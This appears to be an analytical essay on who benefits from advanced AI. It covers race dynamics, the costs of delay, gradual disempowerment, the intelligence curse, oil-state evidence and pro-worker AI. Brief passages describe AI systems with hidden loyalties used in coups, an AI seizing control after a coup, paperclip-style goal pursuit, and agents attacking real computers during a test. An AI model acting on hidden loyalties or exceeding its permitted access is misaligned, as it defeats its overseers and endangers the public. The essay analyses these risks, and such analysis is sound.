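In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, The New Indian Express sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead over China. It cites a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the trailing country sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the trailing country fears catastrophe more, rather than when it has fewer chips. If so, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing might do more than export controls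 to make China careful, though export controls could still give the United States more time to be careful itself.

### Whether these conditions are necessary or sufficient

Safe AI is the condition with the strongest case for being necessary, because no arrangement for incomes or elections would survive if people lost control of AI. The clerk may also need political leverage and protection from a dictator who pays her well, depending partly on what freedom means. Pettit's conception of freedom as non-domination requires both, whereas Sen could count her income as a real gain in freedom even without them.

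The case for the other conditions depends more on circumstances. Income support is necessary only if wages collapse or jobs disappear, which Amodei considers a serious possibility but not a certainty. Reversibility matters because people are likely to make mistakes. Coordination between states is mainly a way to avoid a race. A country with a long enough lead could be careful without an agreement, but that lead would also let it dominate everyone else.

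All six would be hard to achieve together. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance, the chance of achieving all six would be 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a competent and democratic government would be more likely to achieve several at once.

Even then, the clerk might not be free. The conditions are meant to prevent a disaster and share the gains, so they do not change her family's expectations or employers' prejudice. AI might also fail to produce the abundance.

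### The danger of central control

Putting AI under strong central control would make accidents less likely. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. A single project with the same 1 per cent chance would carry about a tenth of that risk, and with no rivals it could spend longer on testing. But that project would control every powerful AI system in the world, so anyone who captured it would face little resistance.

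Bostrom and colleagues accept some of this danger. They imagine AI leading to a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity. They think preventing this may require the option of creating a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, or of placing the whole world under intensive surveillance. They would allow such measures only if a catastrophe would otherwise follow. But somebody has to judge whether it would, and whoever stood to gain control of the world would have a strong motive to say yes. Bostrom and colleagues also want to avoid unnecessary concentration of power, so their criteria conflict.

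One partial solution is to separate the power to stop AI from the power to use it. America's aviation regulator, for example, can ground an airliner but doesn't run an airline. Under Amodei's similar proposal for testing AI, the government could block a model only because of the four dangers he names, and the law would include safeguards against political favouritism. He doubts that either governments or companies could safely be given full control of AI, and wants checks on both.

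This separation is harder to maintain when regulators need wide powers of inspection to find secret projects. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several ways a pause could backfire, one of which is that the apparatus enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could also move AI development into the military, where the public would see less of it, and this might make a coup easier.

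Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to list on the stock market. An agreed slowdown might therefore protect its lead as well as the public. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

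### What a year of delay costs

Delaying advanced AI could lead to deaths as well as prevent them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay benefits people now living only if it lowers the risk of a fatal catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points.

The exact threshold is slightly lower, because people whom AI saved this year could still die in the catastrophe. Let *d* be the share of people who die in a year, *r* the risk of launching now, and *s* the risk of launching a year later. A person chosen at random has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving an immediate launch and a (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) chance of surviving both the wait and a later launch. Waiting is better if *r* − *s* is greater than *d*(1 − *s*). If *d* is 0.75 per cent and the risk today is 10 per cent,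 waiting is justified only if a year's work brings the risk below about 9.3 per cent. If the risk today is under 0.75 per cent, even eliminating it would not justify the wait.

Suppose the two extra years that Amodei hopes for halved the risk. If the risk started at 10 per cent, the delay would save about 5 per cent of humanity on average, against a loss of about 1.5 per cent. If it started at 1 per cent, the delay would save only 0.5 per cent for the same loss, and people now alive would on average be better off without it.

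If AI would prevent only half of deaths, the threshold falls, and a year's delay would need to lower the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points. Slow clinical trials don't lower the threshold in the same way, because delaying AI by a year also delays the eventual cure by a year. The number of years a cure adds matters more. If medicine gave each person it saved another ten years, while a catastrophe took an average of 40 years from everyone, the threshold would be about 0.19 points. Amodei's plan would also slow progress without stopping it, so a year of pacing might delay cures by only a few months.

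This calculation counts only deaths. A dictator might kill few people and still destroy the freedom the clerk hopes for. Suppose a year's delay lowered the risk of extinction by 0.4 points and the risk of permanent dictatorship by 1 point. Judged by deaths alone, the delay would not be worthwhile. But if life under the dictator were half as valuable, the lower risk of dictatorship would be equivalent to reducing extinction risk by another 0.5 points, which would make the delay worthwhile.

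Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who are already alive. Counting future generations, as he did in 2003, would justify much longer delays, because extinction would prevent all their lives. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If AI succeeded, he assumes their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to launch, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the risk that everyone dies, so any risk below 97 per cent would be acceptable by this measure. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

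These limits don't show that anyone should accept such risks when waiting could reduce them. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, the best wait is often between a few months and a few years. But his model assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, because it spreads deaths evenly over an average remaining lifespan of 40 years. The actual figure is less than a third of that, since the world's population is young and most people now alive will die decades from now. The table compares the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same model gives for an annual death rate of 0.75 per cent.

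| Risk if launched now | Fall in that risk each year | Best wait if 2.5% die each year (Bostrom) | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One tenth | None | None |
| 5% | Half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | One tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | One tenth | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | Half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. The lower death rate still makes the case for waiting much stronger when the risk is high and safety improves slowly. Giving less weight to the distant future also favours waiting longer. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years.

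Bostrom would develop AI quickly and save most of the waiting for a brief pause just before launch. Researchers could then test the finished system directly, so he expects safety progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. He would let test results affect the length of the pause, although he expects tests to be better at identifying terrible systems than at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

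Amodei wants to slow down earlier because he thinks researchers can already learn much from today's models. The Hugging Face attack supports him on this point. Bostrom's model assumes that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked real computers during a test.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said the paper's calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's focus on existing people as the correct view overall, but thought it could be part of a more plausible one.

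The best time to launch also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, so the clerk, with her chronic illness, might reasonably accept more risk than a healthy colleague. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. The head of an AI company who mainly wanted to live to see the cures might therefore launch earlier than the public would choose, and the girl in Azerbaijan would face the same danger without any say in the decision.

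## The view that people lose power when their labour is not needed

A well-governed transition requires governments to keep serving their citizens. Some writers doubt that governments would. They think governments and companies treat people well largely because they need people's labour, a need that would disappear if machines did the work. On this view, a billing clerk could lose first her influence and then her income, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

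### Why institutions serve people

A clerk's employer needs her work, so it has to pay her enough to stay. Her government taxes her wages and relies on people like her to staff its offices and its army. She also votes, but only every couple of years, while other people depend on her work all the time.

A government can profit from a citizen's success. Suppose it spends $20,000 training a woman as an accountant, and she then pays an extra $2,000 a year in tax for 30 years. The government gets back $60,000, so even a minister who did not care about her would approve the training. If AI could do accounting for less than she needs to live on, the training would bring in no extra tax. She would then get it only if someone in power wanted her to have it or feared losing her vote.

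A billing clerk's ability to refuse work helps protect her. If she and her colleagues strike, the company can't send out its bills. Automated billing would take away that power, just as automated weapons would take away soldiers' power to refuse orders.

People can lose power this way even if nobody means them harm. A company that keeps its clerks has higher costs than a rival that replaces them, and an army that waits for human approval reacts more slowly than one that doesn't. Organisations that don't automate therefore fall behind those that do. As a result, the economy and government could gradually stop doing what people want, even though each machine in them works as intended.

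### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. AI researchers usually call an AI system "aligned" when it does what people want. The paper applies the word to institutions too, and argues that people keep institutions aligned both deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and without trying, because institutions cannot function without people. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

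In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers. People therefore decide most of what the economy produces, and they can do so mainly because they earn wages. If wages shrank to almost nothing, companies would produce for whoever still had money, which could be wealthy owners, governments, or AI systems that ran businesses and traded with each other.

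Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, the clerk might be richer than she is today, but her share of all spending would be too small to have much effect on what companies produced. In the absolute case, she could not meet her basic needs, because AI companies would outbid her for land and energy. If her income doubled while rent and heating rose tenfold, she could not afford to keep warm, even if films and legal advice were free.

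Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read, and were a growing part of the audience, a harmful belief could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence in the countries around them.

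The state depends on people to pay taxes, provide security and run the legal system. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens. Automated police would not refuse orders. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might become so complicated that citizens could not understand their own rights without asking another AI.

Companies can use their profits to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, so a healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one, even when a government has the power to regulate an industry. Correcting one failure can also create a new weakness. If the government taxed AI companies and paid the clerk an income, it would solve her money problem, but she would then depend on a government that no longer needed her taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that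 redistribution shifts the burden onto the state just when the state has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Later work has both used and disputed this account. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents it as a causal chain in which capable AI spreads through the economy, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Because many systems together cause this harm without anyone intending it, testing each system for dangerous behaviour would not prevent it. The paper therefore focuses on remedies later in the chain, such as making sure that people's needs are met. This would keep displaced workers fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn about relying on this kind of rescue.

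*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this account and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people slowly lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because mass unemployment would reduce the sales that pay for new data centres, and angry voters could restrict AI while politicians still feared them. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires people to accept each step until it is too late to resist. Kulveit and colleagues give one reason they might. In their illustrative model, wages rise for some time before they collapse, so workers would have little reason to protest while protest could still work.

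### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare advanced AI to oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". This is partly because a government that gets most of its income from oil, known as a rentier state, has little to gain from a skilled population. It needs wells, roads and ports, but better schools would not bring in more oil money. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get most of their income from AI to have the same lack of incentive to invest in people.

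Proponents of this view argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley companies, for example, offered free meals and did their employees' laundry because good programmers were scarce and could leave. A company that could rent a better AI programmer for a few thousand dollars a year would have no reason to offer these benefits.

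Drago and Laine expect companies to begin by hiring fewer junior staff, since this saves money without the bad publicity of layoffs. Later systems would replace managers, and in a few companies perhaps even the chief executive. To the common objection that people will always want human teachers, they reply that parents may well want them but could not pay for them without incomes. A government that gained nothing from educated citizens would also have little reason to pay for them.

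One sign of the curse would be a change in where governments get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the American government came to depend on a few AI companies as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, it would have little need for the clerk's taxes.

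AI could be a stronger resource curse than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to guard the wells and staff the ministries. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs too. Even in a generous version of this future, Drago and Laine expect society to become rigid, because nobody could get rich through talent and a family's position would depend on what it owned when AI replaced labour.

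Their argument assumes that incentives prevail in the long run. They list three reasons why states have come to care more about their people over the past few centuries: a change in moral ideas, greater wealth, and the usefulness of free and educated citizens. AI would remove the third reason but greatly increase wealth. A government that could support everyone with a small part of its revenue would need much less goodwill to do so than a poor government would.

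Drago and Laine answer that competition would discourage countries from taxing AI to pay their citizens, because a country that did so could fall behind one that reinvested everything. This matters more when the rivals are closely matched. Suppose one country reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends a tenth of its investment on its citizens and grows by 9 per cent. After ten years the second country's economy would be 9 per cent smaller than its rival's, which it could probably survive. After fifty years it would be 37 per cent smaller. In this case the second country would fall behind slowly, and countries would have time to agree on a minimum payment that all of them would make.

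The two writers do not think the curse is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive and to give ordinary people control of their own systems. By September 2025, Drago had co-founded the company Workshop Labs. In the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), he discussed tacit knowledge, know-how that people never write down, as one barrier that might slow automation.

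### AI-enabled coups

Kulveit, Drago and their co-authors describe how people could lose power without a conspiracy. By contrast, the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar considers a small group that deliberately seizes power, using AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials it would once have had to persuade.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally and not committed to the law. A developer could sell the army systems that were secretly loyal to the developer. Or a few people could have sole use of the best AI, which would let them plan and build weapons faster than anyone could respond. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and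 that several institutions have access to the most powerful ones.

Coups are easier to act against than gradual disempowerment because they depend on particular people who can be stopped. A legislature can forbid an army to use an AI system that obeys one person, but gradual disempowerment would come from the separate decisions of thousands of companies, with no single act to forbid. The remedies can also conflict, because sharing powerful AI among many institutions makes a coup harder but gives those institutions more reason to replace people if they compete.

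A coup that relied on AI might not leave its leaders in charge. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with enormous power and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would give it a good opportunity to take control.

### The evidence from oil states

No country has yet replaced its workers with AI. Oil states are a partial test of this view, because a government can grow rich from oil while needing the work of only a few citizens.

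Early claims that oil prevents democracy were based mostly on evidence from the Middle East. Almost every government there had been authoritarian since independence, so it was hard to separate the effect of oil from that of religion or colonial history. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) therefore compared 113 states around the world between 1971 and 1997, and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tend to make states less democratic.

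Ross tested three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people make fewer demands. These governments can also afford more police and soldiers. Growth based on oil may also not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to produce democracy. Some specialists doubt the explanation about taxes. The political scientist John Waterbury found that harsh taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy. If he is right, the clerk would lose less political influence by being freed from income tax than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

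Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo rejected the link between oil and dictatorship in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries may differ from their neighbours in many other ways that could explain their politics, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006. Countries did not become less democratic as their oil income rose, and the estimated effect on democracy was, if anything, positive. Haber and Menaldo also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Resource wealth was associated with less democracy in 8 countries and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

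Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the results depend on the period studied. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, this raised their share of the profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974. A theory about governments that live on oil money should apply mainly after these changes.

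The figures fit this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 worth per person a year. With a threshold of $500, Andersen and Ross found a fivefold difference. They also explain why Haber and Menaldo found so few cases of the resource curse. Most oil states became a little more democratic after the 1970s, but other states changed much more.

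Oil income's average effect on democracy is small and uncertain. On a scale from 0 to 100, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point if oil's effect changed in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. Oman earned roughly $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, about three times as much, so a simple extrapolation gives a loss of 3 or 14 points. Even with the later date, oil accounts for only about 3 per cent of the changes in oil producers' scores. Andersen and Ross think these estimates are too low because they combine dictatorships with democracies, and other studies find no average effect on democracies.

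Researchers have continued to disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and found that oil had no robust long-run effect on any of them. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours. But Ross (2013), reviewing the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, still considered the evidence robust that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

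The evidence best supports the claim that oil money has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980. It gives much less support to the idea that oil money turns democracies into dictatorships, which is what the clerk in America has to fear. But every oil state has still needed people as soldiers and officials. If AI replaced them too, the effect could be larger than anything in the data, but nobody can estimate its size from the history of oil.

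### The Gulf monarchies

The monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the closest example of how people live when their government does not need their taxes. In 1995, fuel exports were worth 46 per cent of GDP in Kuwait and 34 per cent in Saudi Arabia, according to Ross's figures. Gulf citizens generally pay no tax on their wages and receive free schooling and healthcare, and many have well-paid government jobs. But they have little control over the rulers who provide these benefits. Saudi Arabia has no elected national parliament. Kuwait had one, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. His government has since taken citizenship, on which the benefits depend, from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage.

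In Van Parijs's terms, most Gulf citizens have gained a lot of real freedom, because they have means that their grandparents lacked. Sen could point to their health and education. Pettit would object that they live at the discretion of their rulers, who have stripped some people of their citizenship.

Oil does not guarantee even this much. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single ruler for decades, and they later earned about the same resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the money.

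Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt, as most Gulf monarchs, and especially Oman's, had reason to. This suggests that people received a share because they could threaten their rulers. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove that threat, and rulers could then stop providing for people whose labour is no longer needed.

The Gulf also shows that being needed is not enough to give people power. Migrants do most of the private-sector work there, and in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates they greatly outnumber citizens. Yet they have fewer rights than citizens, whose labour matters less. This is because an employer can replace one migrant with another and the state can deport those who protest. Slave owners also depended on the labour of the people they enslaved. Labour gives people power only when they can withhold it without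 being ruined and the law recognises them as members of the society.

### Whether citizens could keep their power

One counterargument is that strong democratic institutions have survived oil wealth. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, and it put the proceeds into a public fund.

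This reply holds only if institutions can survive without the labour that helped to create them. Norway is not a test of this, because about 70 per cent of its government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil and gas, and its people still do the work. The change must also be slow enough for courts and parliaments to keep up. For example, a democracy would need to decide whom automated weapons should obey before it automated its army.

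A second defence is that the right to vote does not depend on having a job. Politicians in rich democracies are wary of cutting pensions, for example, because so many retired people vote. If most adults lived on a public income, they would share a reason to defend it, and a party that promised to abolish it would probably lose.

But pensioners live in a country that still needs its workers, many of whom are their children and expect to retire themselves. No democracy has existed in which nearly everyone was in the pensioners' position. Election results also depend on people to enforce them. A president who loses an election leaves because officials, police and soldiers would not obey him if he stayed. If machines did those jobs, they would have to be built to obey the election result, even against the defeated president's orders. Voters would also need to form their own opinions, which would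 be difficult if the government or a few companies controlled very persuasive AI.

AI may also strengthen citizens. The clerk can't afford a lawyer or read a thousand-page budget, but a good AI system could give her legal advice and analyse the budget at almost no cost. She could use it to learn that a new rule had unlawfully reduced her payment, find everyone else who had lost money, and help them organise. Governments and large companies already have lawyers and analysts, so cheap expertise might help her more than it helps them.

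This would work only if her AI acted in her interest. If the company that paid her income also ran her AI, the company could weaken her complaint without her noticing. Her AI would also have to be good enough to find mistakes made by the government's AI, although the government could afford far more computing power. Her AI could only argue on her behalf, so even if a court agreed that she was owed the money, she would be paid only if the government obeyed the court.

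## The view that institutions must change before technology can free anyone

An AI lawyer is little help to a billing clerk if the law is against her or the government ignores the courts. Some economists and political writers make a similar argument about technology in general. They say rich countries already produce enough to end poverty and shorten the working week, but have not done so because of who owns companies, who makes the laws and who can bargain. They argue that unless these arrangements change, the gains from more output would mostly go to the people who already benefit.

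A recent American episode supports this view. In 2021 Congress temporarily raised the child tax credit, alongside other pandemic aid. By the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, child poverty fell to 5.2 per cent, the lowest on record. Congress then let the increase lapse, and in 2022 child poverty rose to 12.4 per cent, although the economy grew that year.

People who hold this view disagree about which institutions have to change. Some want workers to have more influence over the machines that companies build and buy. Post-growth economists want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth. Socialists want the public to own automated production.

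### When machines raise wages and when they do not

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, dispute what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages always rise when technology makes workers more productive. Employers hire based on how much one more worker would add, and that amount can fall even as the average worker produces more. Suppose a company has 1,000 bills to send each day and employs ten clerks who each send 100. If new software lets one clerk send them all, output per clerk rises tenfold, but a second clerk would add nothing, so the company has no reason to hire one.

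Machines can still raise wages if they create enough work elsewhere. In the early 1700s it took over 50,000 hours of labour to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 it took 300. Weaving all this cheap yarn into cloth required more workers, so many former spinners became weavers, and weavers lived well for about twenty years.

Power looms then mechanised weaving, as earlier machines had mechanised spinning, but this time no other trade was growing fast enough to take in the workers. The average handloom weaver earned 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he wrote that it could "render the population redundant" (quoted in Knowable Magazine).

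Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers also suffered because they had no power. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force. Weavers who moved into factories also had to let an employer decide when they worked and when they could eat with their families, which they had decided for themselves at home.

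Power looms were not the only cause of the collapse in pay, though. Rates for weaving cloth had been falling since about 1800, and in 1820 Britain still had only about 14,000 power looms, compared with some 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, so the number of people who took it up probably also drove down pay.

### Engels' pause

Acemoglu and Johnson see the weavers as part of a wider failure to share the gains of industry. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Over the 120 years, wages nearly caught up, multiplying by 2.5 while output per worker multiplied by 2.8, but someone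 who started work in 1800 was old by the time the catching up began.

Allen thinks investment ended the pause. The new technology needed a lot of capital, which made capital scarce and raised the rate of profit from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent. In his model, investment comes out of property owners' income, so capital stayed scarce until they had built enough mills and railways from their profits. Wages then rose in line with output. He considers other explanations, such as wars, bad harvests and the tariffs that kept bread expensive until 1846, but finds that his model fits the figures well without them.

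This complicates Acemoglu and Johnson's argument, because it implies that high profits funded the growth that later raised wages. If workers had won a larger share of income in 1810, there might have been less investment. They instead attribute the rise in wages to new tasks in railways, engineering and offices, followed by wider voting rights and stronger unions. The dates fit the new tasks better than the political changes. Real wages began to grow in the 1830s, when railway building expanded rapidly, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871.

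Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that labour's share of national income fell. He corrects Allen's 46 per cent to 39, but his main argument is that cotton cloth and other British manufactures became much cheaper, while workers spent most of their pay on other things. Wages that bought little more food could therefore cost employers as much as before, relative to what they got for their goods. Allen estimates that labour's share fell from 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose to 60 per cent and that profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents.

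On this account, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew by only a little under 0.4 per cent a year in the six decades after 1770. The population was also growing fast enough that, in earlier centuries, it would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical example of machines sharply reducing labour's share of income "must look elsewhere".

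On his figures, output per worker still rose 1.6 times as much as real wages between 1770 and 1840. The weavers' case shows that a machine can ruin people in one trade for a generation, but the national figures are much weaker evidence that wages could not rise until political institutions changed.

### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and Johnson believe that societies choose which technologies to develop, and that they could choose better with AI than Britain did with looms. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Making workers faster does not guarantee this. An electric cable stripper lets an electrician do more jobs a day, but she earns less if the price of each job falls by more than her output rises. A technology is certain to be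 pro-worker only if it creates tasks that require new expertise, as fibre-optic cables did for electricians.

They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000. The first shows an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines stop paying for training. The second suggests diagnoses to a trained mechanic and fills in her paperwork. She can take on harder repairs, but so can novices, who now compete with her. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, and nobody is worse off because hardly anyone knows how to do that work yet.

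For the billing clerk, the first kind of tool would be software that sends out bills automatically. A pro-worker tool might help her find and appeal claims that insurers had wrongly refused, work her company can't currently afford to have anyone do.

More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940, but the new work has not always gone to the people who needed it. Since 1980, automation has mainly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require a degree.

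Acemoglu and colleagues think companies will build too few pro-worker tools if left alone, because they expect to earn more from automation and because many AI researchers regard replacing human abilities as their highest goal. They suggest changing a tax code that favors investment in automation, enforcing competition law, giving workers a say in how employers use AI, and preventing companies from taking workers' expertise without paying for it. Governments could also steer AI in healthcare and education, where they have a lot of influence.

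The obvious objection is that an AI good enough to help an expert will soon be good enough to replace her. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that an AI must be almost perfectly reliable to replace someone but can be useful well before that, just as a doctor does better with an imperfect stethoscope than with none. But people make mistakes too. If clerks get one bill in a hundred wrong, software that gets one in two hundred wrong can already replace them. Amodei also observes that developers often fix their models' weaknesses within months.

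Acemoglu expects AI to have only a small effect on output over the next decade, so he has reason to think people and machines will work together for a long time. If transformative AI did arrive, it could also do nearly all the new tasks, and pro-worker tools would no longer protect the clerk. Until then, those tools could make her harder to replace. She would still have to work for a living, but a manager who mocked her would risk losing her to another company.

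### An economy that aims at enough

Post-growth economists reject growth as a goal for rich countries. They argue that economic activity uses energy and materials that the planet can't keep supplying, and that more income adds little to well-being once people's needs are met. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to AI. They doubt that researchers can align AI with human goals in an economy that does not pursue those goals.

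O'Neill and colleagues expect AI to be less dangerous in a post-growth economy, partly because companies would have less reason to race each other for profit and market share. They would turn the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or move the research into an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

O'Neill and colleagues would also give AI different goals. They prefer "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one to an extreme. In Bostrom's standard cautionary tale, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A target that can always go higher, such as GDP, risks the same kind of failure. O'Neill and colleagues take their targets from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram whose inner ring marks the least that people need and whose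 outer ring marks what the planet can bear. Humanity has already crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries in the outer ring.

Their remaining proposals would limit how much AI can do. Caps on energy and computing power would stop companies from using every gain in efficiency to produce more. The proposals also favour AI tools that answer questions over agents that act by themselves, because people can more easily keep control of a tool.

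O'Neill and colleagues do not test whether a post-growth economy would handle AI more safely. Part of their conclusion follows from their assumptions, because they describe an economy without a commercial race or great inequality and then conclude that it would be safer from both. Governments also race for reasons other than profit. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built a vast secret biological weapons programme, and anthrax that leaked from one of its plants in 1979 killed at least 60 people. The comparison is imperfect because Soviet planners pursued growth and military power as eagerly as anyone. But a post-growth Europe would still have to decide what to do if the United States or China carried on.

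Satisficing is not necessarily safe either. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might never stop checking its count, since it could always become slightly more certain. An AI told to keep everyone fed might likewise take over all the world's farmland to be sure. Restricting AI to tools that only give advice would answer this objection better, since they could not seize anything. But people would still have to do much of the work, such as running farms and hospitals.

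O'Neill and colleagues accept this more readily than Musk or Khosla would. They want AI to do dull and dangerous jobs and leave people the ones they enjoy, but they find that AI is developing in another direction. Across 417 occupations, estimates from 2013 suggested that less satisfying jobs were easier to automate, but with estimates from 2023 this pattern weakens or even reverses. They would use the gains from AI to guarantee everyone a socially useful job, such as restoring the environment or supporting people with mental illness. They sometimes recommend this instead of a basic income, which they fear would leave people without a purpose. But if the clerk's only income came from a guaranteed job, she could not afford to refuse it, which is the problem Van Parijs designed a basic income to avoid.

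### Growth and redistribution

Many economists object that growth has done far more than redistribution to reduce poverty. Nearly 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty in the four decades after 1978, mostly by earning more rather than through redistribution. The World Bank economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay found that the incomes of the poorest fifth usually rise at about the same rate as average incomes. Redistribution is also limited by how much the world produces. World output is somewhat over $20,000 per person a year at American prices, less than a third of American output per person, so dividing it equally would make the clerk poorer.

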